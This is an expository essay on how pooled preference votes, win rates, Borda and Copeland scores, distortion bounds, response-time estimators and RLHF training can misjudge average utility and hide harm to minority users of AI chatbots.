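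Suppose 100 identical users, with β equal to 1, choose A over B in 70% of comparisons. The fixed part of their utility is then 0.85 points higher for A than for B. If their tastes change between occasions, a user who picks B is better off with B that time, perhaps because they are in a hurry and B is brief. Free choice is then worth 0.36 points more on average than always getting A. If the picks of B are mistakes, free choice is worth only 0.59 points more than always getting B, while always getting A is worth 0.85 more. The same votes are therefore consistent with imposing A lowering these users' average welfare by 0.36 points or raising it by 0.25.

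The two measures differ by a simple amount:

$$S = \sum_j P_j\,u(j) \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(-\sum_j P_j \ln P_j\Big)$$

The first sum is the expected fixed utility of whatever the person picks, which is the right measure if the random term is error. The bracket is the entropy of the choices, which is zero when someone always picks the same option and largest when they pick all options equally often. On the taste view, this entropy counts as a benefit, and in the three-chatbot example it accounts for 0.61 of the 6.89 points.

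*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) takes the error view. Users choose noisily among AI models, and welfare is the expected utility of the model they pick. The paper shows that adding a model can make users worse off, because they sometimes pick it over a better one. When C is added for a majority user who had only A, the user picks C 12% of the time and their expected utility drops from 6 to 5.76. The log-sum instead rises to 6.13, and it can never fall when an option is added.

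If everyone gets the same option, it doesn't matter whether the random term reflects errors of perception or changes of taste, because a term that averages zero adds nothing to the option's expected utility. Where users do have a choice, a developer could try to tell the two apart by letting raters look again with more time. Errors should become rarer, while changes of taste should persist. Both surely occur, since someone who skims two long answers can pick the wrong one, and someone can also want a quick fix at work and a full explanation at home without making a mistake.

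### Decisive raters

Choices reveal only the product of β and utility, so comparisons of preferences between people are unreliable when their β differs. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out in 1993 that researchers who compare fitted utilities from different groups can mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in taste.

In the running example, minority users prefer B to A by eight points and have a β of 1. If the gap were two points and their β were 4, they would vote exactly the same way, but A would have the higher average utility, by 0.1 points. A developer who fits a separate model to each rater and sets β at 1 for everyone would miss this. The fitted utilities would be β times the true utilities, so more decisive raters would count for more. Pooled fitting has the opposite bias, since it gives the least influence to people with settled views, as Aouad and colleagues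 showed.

People can be decisive without caring much. They may know the subject, be paying close attention, or face an easy comparison. A user can see immediately which of two short greetings is friendlier but be unsure which of two legal arguments is sound, even though far more depends on the second choice. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) models choices that depend on both the gap in utility and how hard the options are to compare. For three options, it finds that if the pair with the widest gap is also the hardest to compare, the model is compatible with any degree of consistency on the three pairs, so consistency is then weak evidence of the size of the gaps.

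Another approach is to fix the unit by convention, for instance by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. A, B and C are then worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to majority users and 0, 1 and 0.5 to minority users. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.15 for C, which equal the mean win rates with error-free votes. The match is exact because each group's utilities happen to be evenly spaced. Even so, someone who reads these win rates as average utility has to believe that the distance from worst to best is equally important for everyone.

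### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a less arbitrary unit, the smallest improvement a person can notice, and treated it as equal for everyone. Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can notice the just-noticeable difference. For example, if someone can't tell a 300-word answer from a 301-word one but can tell it from a 400-word one, their just-noticeable difference is somewhere between 1 and 100 words.

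Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give this idea a modern defence. They argue that consumer choices alone are enough to compare people's gains and losses. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, blame the usual scepticism about such comparisons on the assumption that indifference is transitive, so that someone who is indifferent between each pair of neighbours in a chain must also be indifferent between its ends. Real perception doesn't work like that. One extra word never matters, but a hundred of them do. Counting the noticeable steps between two options gives a utility scale that is almost unique. They then prove that, given a very weak monotonicity condition on society's preferences, society must maximise

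$$W(a) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(a)}{\delta_i}$$

where $\delta_i$ is person *i*'s just-noticeable difference.

In a logistic choice model, this weighting amounts to using choice consistency as the common unit. Psychologists often define the just-noticeable difference as the gap that a person judges correctly 75% of the time. That gap is $\ln 3/\beta$, so dividing by it is the same as multiplying by β, up to a constant. Decisive raters then get extra weight on principle, rather than as a side effect of ignoring differences in β.

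The principle has awkward consequences. A professional editor notices differences in prose that someone still learning the language does not, so the editor's preferences would count for more, even if the learner depends on the answer and the editor is merely curious. The same editor would count for less when tired at the end of a long shift. It is also unclear why every noticeable step should be equally good for a person. Even within a single sense such as touch, the step from no weight to a barely perceptible one probably does not feel the same size as the step from that to a slightly heavier one.

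Argenziano and Gilboa could reply that every way of adding up utilities needs a unit and that theirs at least comes from observed behaviour. That is a fair point, especially when the raters have similar skills and equal time. It is weakest when one group finds the answers harder to read than another, as the minority does in the running example.

### What anonymous votes leave open

All of these methods require data on how consistently each *person* chooses. Most preference datasets and leaderboards pool votes from many people, which mixes each person's inconsistency with disagreement between people.

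Suppose 68% of users prefer A to B by one point, 32% prefer B by 4.7 points, and β is 1 for everyone. A's win rate is

$$0.68\,\sigma(1) + 0.32\,\sigma(-4.7) \approx 0.500$$

A population in which nobody cares either way would also produce a 50% win rate. Yet in the divided population, B is better on average by about 0.8 points, and choosing A would badly disappoint a third of the users. Collecting more votes would not reveal this difference, because the win rate would stay at about 50%.

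The example illustrates the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled votes avoid this result only if they rise linearly with the utility gap. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, without assumptions about the random terms, even a single person who picks A most of the time might have a higher average utility for B, if the random terms often favour A slightly and occasionally favour B by a lot.

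Forced choices add another ambiguity, because a rater who has to pick one of two answers cannot say that they are equally good or that it depends. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between raters, these unreported judgments, or both.

Asking each user the question twice would distinguish the two populations, because 73% of users in the divided population would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% in the indifferent one. This requires recording which votes came from the same person, but not the person's identity.

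### Two comparisons per rater

Asking a rater different questions is more informative than repeating the same one. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out how many different questions are needed when a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. They assume that each rater's weights form a vector of length one, and that a developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction in feature space, for example in warmth alone.

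Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Suppose a developer asks many raters one question each, every question in a random direction. The developer adds the question's direction to a running total if the rater picks the response further along it, and subtracts it otherwise. For each kind of rater, the parts perpendicular to that kind's arrow cancel, leaving a total that points along the arrow. Because every arrow has the same length, the grand total points along the average arrow.

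This is consistent with the 50% example, because the equal lengths supply the missing information. One rater can still care more than another about one pair, but not about everything. Ge and colleagues adopt unit length because scale can't be inferred from rankings. That convention is reasonable for a theorem, but as a claim about people it is as contestable as rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

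One comparison per rater cannot show how widely utilities vary. Every question splits raters evenly if half want the exact opposite of what the other half want, but also if tastes are spread equally in all directions. Asking each rater two questions distinguishes these cases. With two opposed camps, a rater's answer about warmth may perfectly predict their answer about detail, but if tastes are evenly spread, the two answers are unrelated. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the entire distribution of tastes, and that the number of raters needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the precision required. A single comparison is also enough if raters can mark their preference as strong or weak, provided that "strong" means the same gap in utility for everyone.

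Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and co-authors reached a similar conclusion for raters who sometimes make mistakes. If each rater makes only one comparison, a developer who wants to avoid very unequal outcomes cannot determine from the data which of two responses to favour.

### Best-of-three choices

Pairwise choices also don't show which options appeal to the same people. Suppose X, Y and Z tie in every head-to-head comparison. If X and Y are near-copies, half the raters will pick Z when offered all three, a quarter will pick X and a quarter will pick Y. If the three are unrelated, a third will pick each. Calculating a log-sum requires this information, because a near-copy adds little to the value of a set.

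*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies the problem in the probit model, where utilities follow a joint normal distribution and can be correlated across options. It proves that pairwise comparisons cannot recover the correlations. This is plausible because three options give only three pairwise win rates but have four unknowns: two differences in average utility and three numbers for how the utilities vary together, minus one for the arbitrary scale. Under suitable structural conditions, asking people for their favourite of three options is enough to recover the correlations.

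### Response times

Response times are a third kind of data, and collecting them requires no extra questions. People decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so a rater's response time is evidence about how much the options differ in utility for that rater.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test that assumes only that a wider gap means a faster choice, with the same relation between gap and speed for everyone. It needs no assumption about the shape of the random terms. Each vote is timed from when the rater sees the pair, and the test tracks the running count of votes for A and B. If A is never behind in this count, A's average utility is at least as high as B's. In the running example with error-free votes, the minority decides first because it has more at stake. B therefore leads by 30 votes to 0 before A wins by 70 to 30, and the test is inconclusive. This is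 a useful warning in the original example, where B is better, but the test is also inconclusive in the variant where the minority prefers B by only two points and A is slightly better.

Getting an actual average requires a more specific model. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold *b* in favour of one. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed *v* equal to the difference in utility. The chance of picking that option is σ(2*bv*), so the model reduces to the ordinary logistic one if we ignore response times, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes. From choices alone we can estimate only *b* times *v*. Response times let us separate the two, since a higher threshold makes people slower and a larger difference in utility makes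 them faster.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility from anonymous raters who each make a single choice. Their estimate of the average gap is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

where $z_i$ is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B, and the weight $w_b$ depends on the response time $t_i$. With a threshold of 1, a vote after a quarter of a time unit has a weight of 3. After half a unit the weight is 1, and after a whole unit it is 0.16. The researchers prove that this is the only smooth weighting that gives the right average for every possible mix of preferences. They estimate the threshold from the fastest answers, because how rarely people answer almost instantly depends mainly on how far the evidence has to travel.

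The method can distinguish the two populations that both have a 50% win rate. With a threshold of one half, which corresponds to a β of 1, indifferent users take 0.25 time units on average whichever way they vote. In the divided population, votes for A take 0.23 units on average and votes for B take 0.15, because most of the votes for B come from people who feel strongly.

In simulations by Echenique and colleagues, the error of the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit stopped shrinking as data accumulated, while the error of their method kept falling. They also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On a measure of agreement with a benchmark, where 1 is perfect, their method reached about 0.998 and the ordinary fit about 0.994, so the ordinary fit had little error to correct. The benchmark was also questionable because it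 averaged separate Bradley-Terry fits for each participant, and such fits give more weight to people who choose more consistently.

The main assumption is that all raters share one threshold. Echenique and colleagues say that this amounts to giving everyone the same β, and accept that caution may vary between people and over time. Response times can therefore be used to recover average utility once we assume a common unit, but they don't establish how to compare utilities between people.

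Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times. Recording them would take almost no effort, but using them would be harder. Laboratory tasks usually involve options that people can take in at a glance, whereas someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss a correction for time spent taking in the options, but it would have to account for the length of each answer and each person's reading speed. Careless raters are also a problem, because someone who clicks at random after one second would count as having a very strong preference.

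## How much average utility the win-rate winner can lose

Anonymous votes cannot always show which option has the highest average utility, but choosing the option with the highest win rate might still guarantee an average utility close to the best available. If that guarantee were strong enough, a developer could rely on win rates without knowing who has the most at stake.

The standard measure of such a guarantee is distortion. It compares the average utility of the best option with the average utility of the option that a voting rule selects. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the first to the second in any population of voters. A rule with a distortion of 1 always selects the best option, and a rule with a distortion of 3 always achieves at least a third of the best option's average utility. In the three-chatbot example, choosing A instead of B gives a ratio of 5.9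 to 4.2, or 1.40, but other populations could give a larger ratio.

### Rankings without errors

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion to voting theory in 2006. Most early work assumed that voters rank the options by utility without error. The loss then has no limit unless something restricts the utilities. Dividing every majority user's utilities in the running example by 100 changes nobody's ranking, so A still wins. But A's average utility is now 0.042 and B's is 2.4, about 58 times as much. Dividing by a large enough number makes this ratio as large as we like.

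*Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) rules this out by giving each person one unit of utility to divide among the options. The loss can still be large. Suppose there are 100 options, half the voters rank *a* first, the other half rank *b* first, and the rule picks *a*. The people who prefer *b* might value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the people who prefer *a* might value every option at about 0.01. Then the average utility is 0.505 for *b* and 0.005 for *a*, a ratio of 101. Picking at random helps, but the worst-case ratio, called the distortion, still grows at least with the square root of the number of options. If ten equal groups each have a different favourite, at least one favourite has a 10% or lower chance of being picked, and the group that wants it may be the only one with a strong preference.

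This theory also leads to odd recommendations. Among rules that don't randomise, plurality has the lowest possible distortion up to a constant factor, although it ignores everything except first choices. The Borda count has unbounded distortion, as does any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner.

### Adding inconsistent choices

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) get much better guarantees in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by assuming that users sometimes vote for the option they value less. In their model, utilities range from 0 to 1 and can differ between users in any way. Each user votes according to a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities, with the same choice sharpness β for everyone, and the number of votes is unlimited.

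Slips help because people who barely care split their votes almost evenly. When the majority's utilities are a hundredth of their original size and β is 1 on the ten-point scale, majority users pick A barely more than half the time, while minority users still pick B almost every time. A's win rate falls from 70% to 35%, so B wins.

To turn this into a guarantee, Gölz and colleagues trap the logistic curve between straight lines. When a user prefers *a* to *b*, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope *k* = β/4. It also lies above the line that joins its values at gaps of 0 and 1, which has slope ℓ = σ(β) − ½. When the user prefers *b*, the two lines swap places. Since utilities are never negative, averaging over users gives

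$$\ell\,U(a) - k\,U(b) \;\le\; p_{ab} - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; k\,U(a) - \ell\,U(b)$$

Suppose *a* wins at least half of its comparisons with *b*. The middle term is then zero or more, so the right-hand side must be too. It follows that *b*'s average utility is at most *D* times *a*'s, where

$$D = \frac{k}{\ell} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5, *k* is 1.25 and ℓ is 0.49, so *D* is about 2.5. The majority winner between two options therefore provides at least about 40% of the loser's average utility, no matter how users' preferences differ.

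The same argument applies to maximal lotteries. On average, a maximal lottery does not lose to any option, including the best one, so its distortion is at most *D*.

Borda takes two steps. Let *w* be the Borda winner, *o* the option with the highest average utility, and Ū the average utility of the pool of opponents. Writing *B* for the Borda score and averaging the linear bounds over the pool gives

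$$k\,U(w) - \ell\,\bar U \;\ge\; B(w) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\ge\; B(o) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\ge\; \ell\,U(o) - k\,\bar U$$

Borda scores average ½ over the pool, so the winner's score is at least ½ and the left-hand side is at least zero. Therefore Ū ≤ *D* *U*(*w*). Substituting this into the comparison between the two ends gives *U*(*o*) ≤ *D*² *U*(*w*). At β = 5, *U*(*o*) is at most about 6.4 times *U*(*w*).

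Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since proved a ceiling of 2*D* on Borda's distortion when all opponents count equally, so it grows in proportion to β rather than β². They prove the same ceiling for the Copeland rule. The older ceiling is lower for β below about 3.8.

### A small minority with a lot at stake

No rule can guarantee better than *D* if each user makes only one comparison and there are many options. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which the votes contain no useful information.

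In an example with β = 5, about 2.5% of users value option *a* at 1 and every other option at 0. The other 97.5% value *a* at 0 and every other option at 0.01. Minority users pick *a* 99.3% of the time, while majority users, who are nearly indifferent, pick it 48.8% of the time. Across all users, *a*'s win rate is exactly 50% against every opponent, and the other options also tie with one another. But *a* has an average utility of 0.0247, about 2.5 times the 0.0098 of each other option. Because all the options tie, a rule can only guess which one is *a*, and with enough options it will almost always guess wrong.

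If each user makes several comparisons, a rule could use patterns within each person's votes, so the proof no longer covers every rule. It still covers any rule that almost never selects an option that loses all its head-to-head contests, including Borda and maximal lotteries.

Borda can do worse than *D* because it compares options through intermediaries. The best option might only tie with *b* despite having higher average utility, while a poor option *c* might narrowly beat *b* despite having lower average utility. If most of the pool consists of copies of *b*, then *c* has a higher Borda score than the best option, even though the two are rarely compared directly.

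The table shows the formulas' results for three values of β. The second column helps interpret β by giving the chance that a user picks an option worth 0 over one worth 1.

| β | Chance of picking the worst over the best | Maximal lottery | Borda, at least | Borda, at most (Gölz and colleagues) | Borda, at most (Alipour and Goyal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
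| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The guarantees weaken as users become more consistent, and disappear in the limit of error-free votes, because inconsistency is the only thing in anonymous votes that reflects how strongly people prefer one option to another.

A rule with a better worst-case guarantee can do worse on a particular population. In the running example, β = 1 on a ten-point scale corresponds to β = 10 on a scale from 0 to 1. At this β, the maximal lottery chooses A and loses a factor of 1.40, within the factor of 5 its guarantee allows. Borda chooses B and loses nothing, although its guarantee is weaker.

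The model also gives a reason to prefer pairwise comparisons to counting favourites. Suppose there are 100 options and β is 5. One option has a utility of 1 for 2% of users and 0 for the rest, while each of the other 99 has a utility of 1 for the remaining 98% of users and 0 for the 2%. Most users split their first choices among those 99, so the unpopular option wins a plurality vote, with 1/49 of the average utility of any other option. Alipour and Goyal prove that plurality's distortion grows with the number of options or exponentially with β, whichever is slower.

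### When the model must stay near its starting point

These results assume that the developer can choose any option. In practice, RLHF penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that this can make the loss of average utility much larger. They model the penalty as a fixed limit on how far the model may move, and compare the trained model's average utility with the highest possible within that limit.

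Suppose there are three responses to a prompt, and β is 5. For 97% of users, *c* is worth 1, *a* is worth 0.2 and *b* is worth 0. For the other 3%, *b* is worth 1, and *a* and *c* are worth 0. The comparison data contain *c* 150 times as often as either *a* or *b*, so nearly every comparison involving *a* or *b* is against *c*. Against *c*, *b* wins 3.6% of the time, mostly because 3% of users strongly prefer it, while *a* wins only 3.2%. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore scores *b* above *a*, although *a* would beat *b* in 71% of direct comparisons.

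The error is harmless if the developer can choose *c*, which has both the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model produces *a* and *b* equally often and almost never produces *c*, as might happen if the data came from a stronger model. If the limit on drift keeps *c* out of reach, training shifts probability from *a* to *b*. Average utility is then 0.03 instead of 0.19, lower by a factor of 6.5. At β = 10, in a version with a minority of about one user in 2,200 and even more lopsided data, average utility falls by a factor of 220. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same problem because it produces the same results as RLHF in this model.

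Nash learning from human feedback keeps the guarantee of *D* however tight the limit is. It trains the model against opponents subject to the same limit, including the best model the limit allows. In the example it would choose *a*, which beats *b* head-to-head.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data come from the starting model itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF that caps extreme reward scores. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model produces. If the two distributions match, the distortion of RLHF is at most proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

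If response frequencies in the data and the starting model differ, let *M* be an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model. In what the researchers call a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to β times *M*, apart from logarithmic factors. *M* grows slowly with the ratio, since it must be at least 6.9 if a response is 1,000 times as common in the data as in the starting model, and at least 13.8 if it is a million times as common.

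The two papers agree about the exponential case. Gölz and colleagues' construction of it requires *c* to be very rare in the starting model. At β = 5, their proof gives *c* a probability below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so *M* is more than 700.

Large values of *M* may be less unusual than this suggests, because the ratio multiplies over the words of a response. If each word of a 500-word answer is 10% more likely under the data than under the starting model, the answer contributes about 48 to *M*. A large *M* makes a large loss possible, but the loss occurs only if the pattern of preferences is also unfavorable. Still, a developer who has raters compare responses sampled from the starting model faces less risk of a large loss than one who uses a dataset written by other models.

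A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* states that RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model when the distributions match. The theorem in the abstract is weaker because it compares RLHF with the best guarantee any such method can offer, and at β = 5 that guarantee still allows a 2.5-fold loss in average utility.

### Typical populations, the zero point and β

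Distortion describes the worst possible population, and the loss in real populations may be much smaller. Boutilier and colleagues also studied an average case, in which each person's utility for each option is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the rankings are error-free, the Borda count maximises expected average utility in this case. With three options, a person's first, second and third choices have expected utilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which are evenly spaced, like Borda points.

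Someone who knew only the rankings in the running example and accepted this assumption would estimate 0.60 for A and 0.575 for B, and would be right to choose A. But the assumption makes every ranking equally likely for every person, which Boutilier and colleagues call unrealistic. It excludes near-copies and lasting groups with shared tastes. Their tests on simulated and real data still found very low average losses for the Borda count.

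Halpern and colleagues define distortion for a given set of vote shares, so the worst case covers only populations that could have produced those votes. That makes the definition more useful to a developer who already has data.

All these ratios require utilities to be comparable between people and to have a common zero. If we add 10 points to every utility in the running example, the votes stay the same and B is still 1.7 points better than A on average, but the ratio falls from 1.40 to 1.12. The guarantee *D* instead rises from 5 to 10, because utilities now go up to 20 and β is therefore 20 after rescaling. A statement that a rule loses at most half the available utility therefore means little until someone has decided what counts as zero utility.

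The hard case also depends on a majority who get a utility of only 0.01 from even their best option. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would rule this case out, but only by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake.

Developers rarely measure β. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of 4.6, assuming a user picks their least preferred option over their most preferred one 1% of the time. This makes *D* 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. If the true rate were one in 10,000, β would be 9.2 and *D* would be 4.6. Observed error rates could also make β look too low, because someone who clicks the wrong button 1% of the time will do so even when the right answer is obvious, however strongly they feel about it.

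### What the bounds mean for leaderboards

Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena by treating each combination of a user and a prompt as a separate voter. A model's average utility is then its usefulness for a random user with a random task. Differences between tasks matter as much as differences between people. Even if all users had the same tastes, a ranking could place a model that is slightly better at common, easy tasks above one that is much better at rare, difficult ones.

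A Bradley-Terry leaderboard has the same worst case as Borda if it draws both models in each comparison independently from the same list. At β = 5, another model on the board could have about 3.5 times the top model's average utility. If all models appear equally often, that ratio can't exceed about five.

Uneven matchmaking can remove this ceiling. Suppose a model is worth one third to each of three equal groups of users, and a second model is worth nothing to the first group and 0.488 to each of the others. At β = 5, the second model wins 51% of comparisons with the first, although average utility drops from 0.333 to 0.325. Each later model beats the previous one in the same way. It is worth nothing to the group that liked the previous model most, and its total utility for the other two groups is slightly less than the previous model's total. By the fifth model, average utility is down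 to 0.244, and it approaches zero if the chain continues. If the site almost always compares neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise at every step and the last model ranks first.

Gölz and colleagues find this concerning because Arena gives new and leading models extra battles. But Arena's pairing is much less extreme than the chain, and its reweighting corrects some of the unevenness. The example is better read as a warning about testing each new model mainly against its immediate predecessors.

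They also ask whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would give better leaderboards. Alipour and Goyal's results suggest that Copeland would not improve the worst case much when pairing is even, since its distortion is also close to β when β is large. However, once every pair has enough votes, Copeland's result does not depend on how often each pair was compared. A maximal lottery has a better guarantee, though it gives no ranking. For large β, any deterministic rule that uses only head-to-head margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about five eighths of β, compared with half of β for the lottery.

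Under these assumptions, a large enough head-to-head lead shows which of two models is better on average. Win rates are most misleading when some users lose the full range of utility and everyone else gains just enough to offset the loss. At β = 5, the worst case is 26% of users losing 1 and 74% gaining 0.35. The two models are then equally good on average, but the one most users prefer wins 63% of comparisons. A model that is worse on average can't win more than that, so a win rate above 63% shows that a model is better.

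Calculating this threshold requires a common utility scale and a value for β, but not a common zero, because the threshold depends only on differences in utility. It is just over 50% at β = 1 and 74% at β = 10, and with error-free votes only a 100% win rate would be enough. On Arena's scale, a 63% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 95 points, far more than the 22 points between the first and fifteenth models on its software and IT board.

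## Which aggregates hide harm to a minority

A guarantee about average utility does not specify who loses. In the three-chatbot example, choosing A over B lowers utility by an average of 1.7 points per person, but seventy users gain one point each and thirty lose eight each.

A single number can hide how much the minority loses. A would still have a 70% win rate over B if each minority user lost a tenth of a point instead of eight points.

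A win rate can also hide who is in the minority. If A and B answer 100 prompts and A wins 70% of the votes, every user might have preferred B on 30 prompts, or the same 30% of users might have preferred B on all 100. Most people can accept the first pattern, but the second serves the same group badly on every prompt.

A win rate can also hide whether the winning option is harmful, because a comparison shows only which of two options is better. If we subtract 7 from every utility in the example and let zero stand for getting no answer, every vote stays the same and A still wins. But A is now worth −1 to each majority user and −7 to each minority user, so both groups would be better off with no answer.

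Someone who gets the one they like less of two good answers has lost something, but the loss may be only a matter of taste. Harm therefore has to be measured against a baseline, such as no answer, the previous model or some minimum standard.

### What group shares do to a win rate

Let *m* be the minority's share of raters, and let $w_{\text{maj}}$ and $w_{\text{min}}$ be an option's win rates within each group. The overall win rate is

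$$W = (1-m)\,w_{\text{maj}} + m\,w_{\text{min}}$$

Suppose the minority is 10% of raters, and an option wins 55% of majority comparisons but only 20% of minority ones. Then the overall win rate *W* is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 20% = 51.5%, and the option wins. In Elo-style points, it leads by 10 overall and by 35 among the majority, but trails by 241 among the minority.

A 10% minority can move the overall win rate by at most ten points, even if it switches from unanimous support to unanimous opposition. If an option's win rate among the majority is above 55.6%, it wins even if every minority vote goes against it. A 1% minority can move the overall win rate by at most one point, which is less than the three-point margin of error on 1,000 votes.

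The gap is easy to find if someone records which group each voter belongs to. Among 1,000 votes, about 100 would come from the 10% minority, enough to estimate that its win rate is between roughly 12% and 28%. A representative sample alone doesn't reveal the gap, since it only ensures that the minority gets its 10% weight.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, an early demonstration of the same effect in training, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In 80% of the simulated preference data the more positive text won, and in the other 20% the shorter text won. After ordinary RLHF, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The paper also proves that the gap between a pooled reward and a group's own reward has a minimum size, which grows as the group's tastes become more distinctive and its share shrinks.

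In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with conflicting preferences, and the researchers varied the groups' relative size. The first two columns of percentages show how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column gives their average, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, weighted by size |
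|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a 10:1 majority-to-minority ratio, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance, yet its accuracy weighted by group size is slightly higher than at 1:1. Chakraborty and colleagues report accuracy with both groups counted equally, which falls from 68.6% to 56.8%. A developer who tested the model on a random sample of its data would see the weighted figure and miss the poor minority accuracy.

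They also compared the trained language models with the model before training. At 10:1, the trained model won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's in one pair of groups, with similar results in two others. Taken at face value, these results mean that training left the minority worse off. But each test used only 50 prompts, so a single 45% result could easily occur by chance if the true rate were 50%.

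The raters of the film reviews differ only in taste, since a long review harms nobody. The minority's loss was still avoidable, because the majority hardly cared about length. A model could have pleased both groups by writing short, positive reviews, and the researchers' method produced a model that did.

### The same average with a different spread

Average utility can also hide a conflict. Suppose everybody in one population values options A and B at 5. In another, half the people value A at 10 and B at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and B at 10. In both populations, the win rate is 50% and each option has an average utility of 5. Only the spread of utilities differs, with a standard deviation of 0 in the first population and 5 in the second.

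If people would get a utility of 4 without any chatbot, releasing A harms nobody in the first population but harms half of the second, who are left with nothing. No one could learn this from the average, even if they knew it exactly. Asking people twice, or asking how strongly they feel, would distinguish the two populations.

A Bradley-Terry fit gives A and B equal scores in both cases, which at least shows that neither is better overall. Real reward models may score one response clearly higher even when raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs of responses on which annotators agreed with pairs on which they were split. Reward models gave both kinds of pair similar gaps in score, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

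Raters can disagree without anyone being harmed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements on each example in a set of open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well where annotators' preferences diverged, although the responses were of similar overall quality. Someone who gets "time is a river" but would have preferred "time is a weaver" is not harmed much. A wide spread in ratings shows where to look for harm, but someone still has to examine those cases to find out whether there was any.

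### What each aggregate leaves out

One way to compare aggregates is to see which ones change when each minority user loses 80 points from A instead of eight. Win rates, Borda scores and Copeland scores stay the same, and a fitted reward score barely changes, but A's average utility falls from 4.2 to −17.4.

| Aggregate | How much the losers lose | Who they are | Whether the winner is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
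| Head-to-head win rate | Hidden, because every loss counts as one vote | Hidden unless votes carry group labels | Hidden |
| Borda score | Mostly hidden, because a loss counts by places in a ranking | Hidden unless votes carry group labels | Hidden |
| Copeland score | Hidden, along with how many people lose | Hidden, and lost for good if only majority verdicts are kept | Hidden |
| Average reward | Mostly hidden, because large losses are compressed | Hidden when one model is fitted to everyone | Hidden, because the zero point is arbitrary |
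| Average utility | Counted in full, but other people's gains can cancel it | Hidden unless reported by group | Visible on average, if zero has a meaning |

Average utility does best, but it is the only aggregate in the table that nobody can calculate from anonymous votes. Even if the utility scale has a meaningful zero, the average can be positive while a few people are seriously harmed.

Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable options. This gives it an advantage among the measures that need only votes, because it can protect a minority that a head-to-head vote overrides. Suppose a user asks about a local planning dispute, and there are three possible answers: P takes the majority's side, Q is balanced, and R is vague. Of 100 raters, 55 rank them P, Q, R and 45 rank them Q, R, P. P beats both Q and R by 55 votes to 45, so the head-to-head vote and the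 Copeland rule both choose P. The Borda count gives Q 145 points, P 110 and R 45, so it chooses Q, which nobody ranks last.

More generally, suppose the majority puts P one place above Q, and a minority with share *m* puts Q *d* places above P. Borda sides with the minority when

$$m\,d > 1 - m$$

With three options, *d* is at most 2, so the minority must be more than a third of raters. The 30 minority users in the running example fall just short. A 10% minority needs *d* to be at least 10, which requires at least 11 options. A small minority can therefore meet the threshold only if the pool is large and the minority ranks many options between P and Q.

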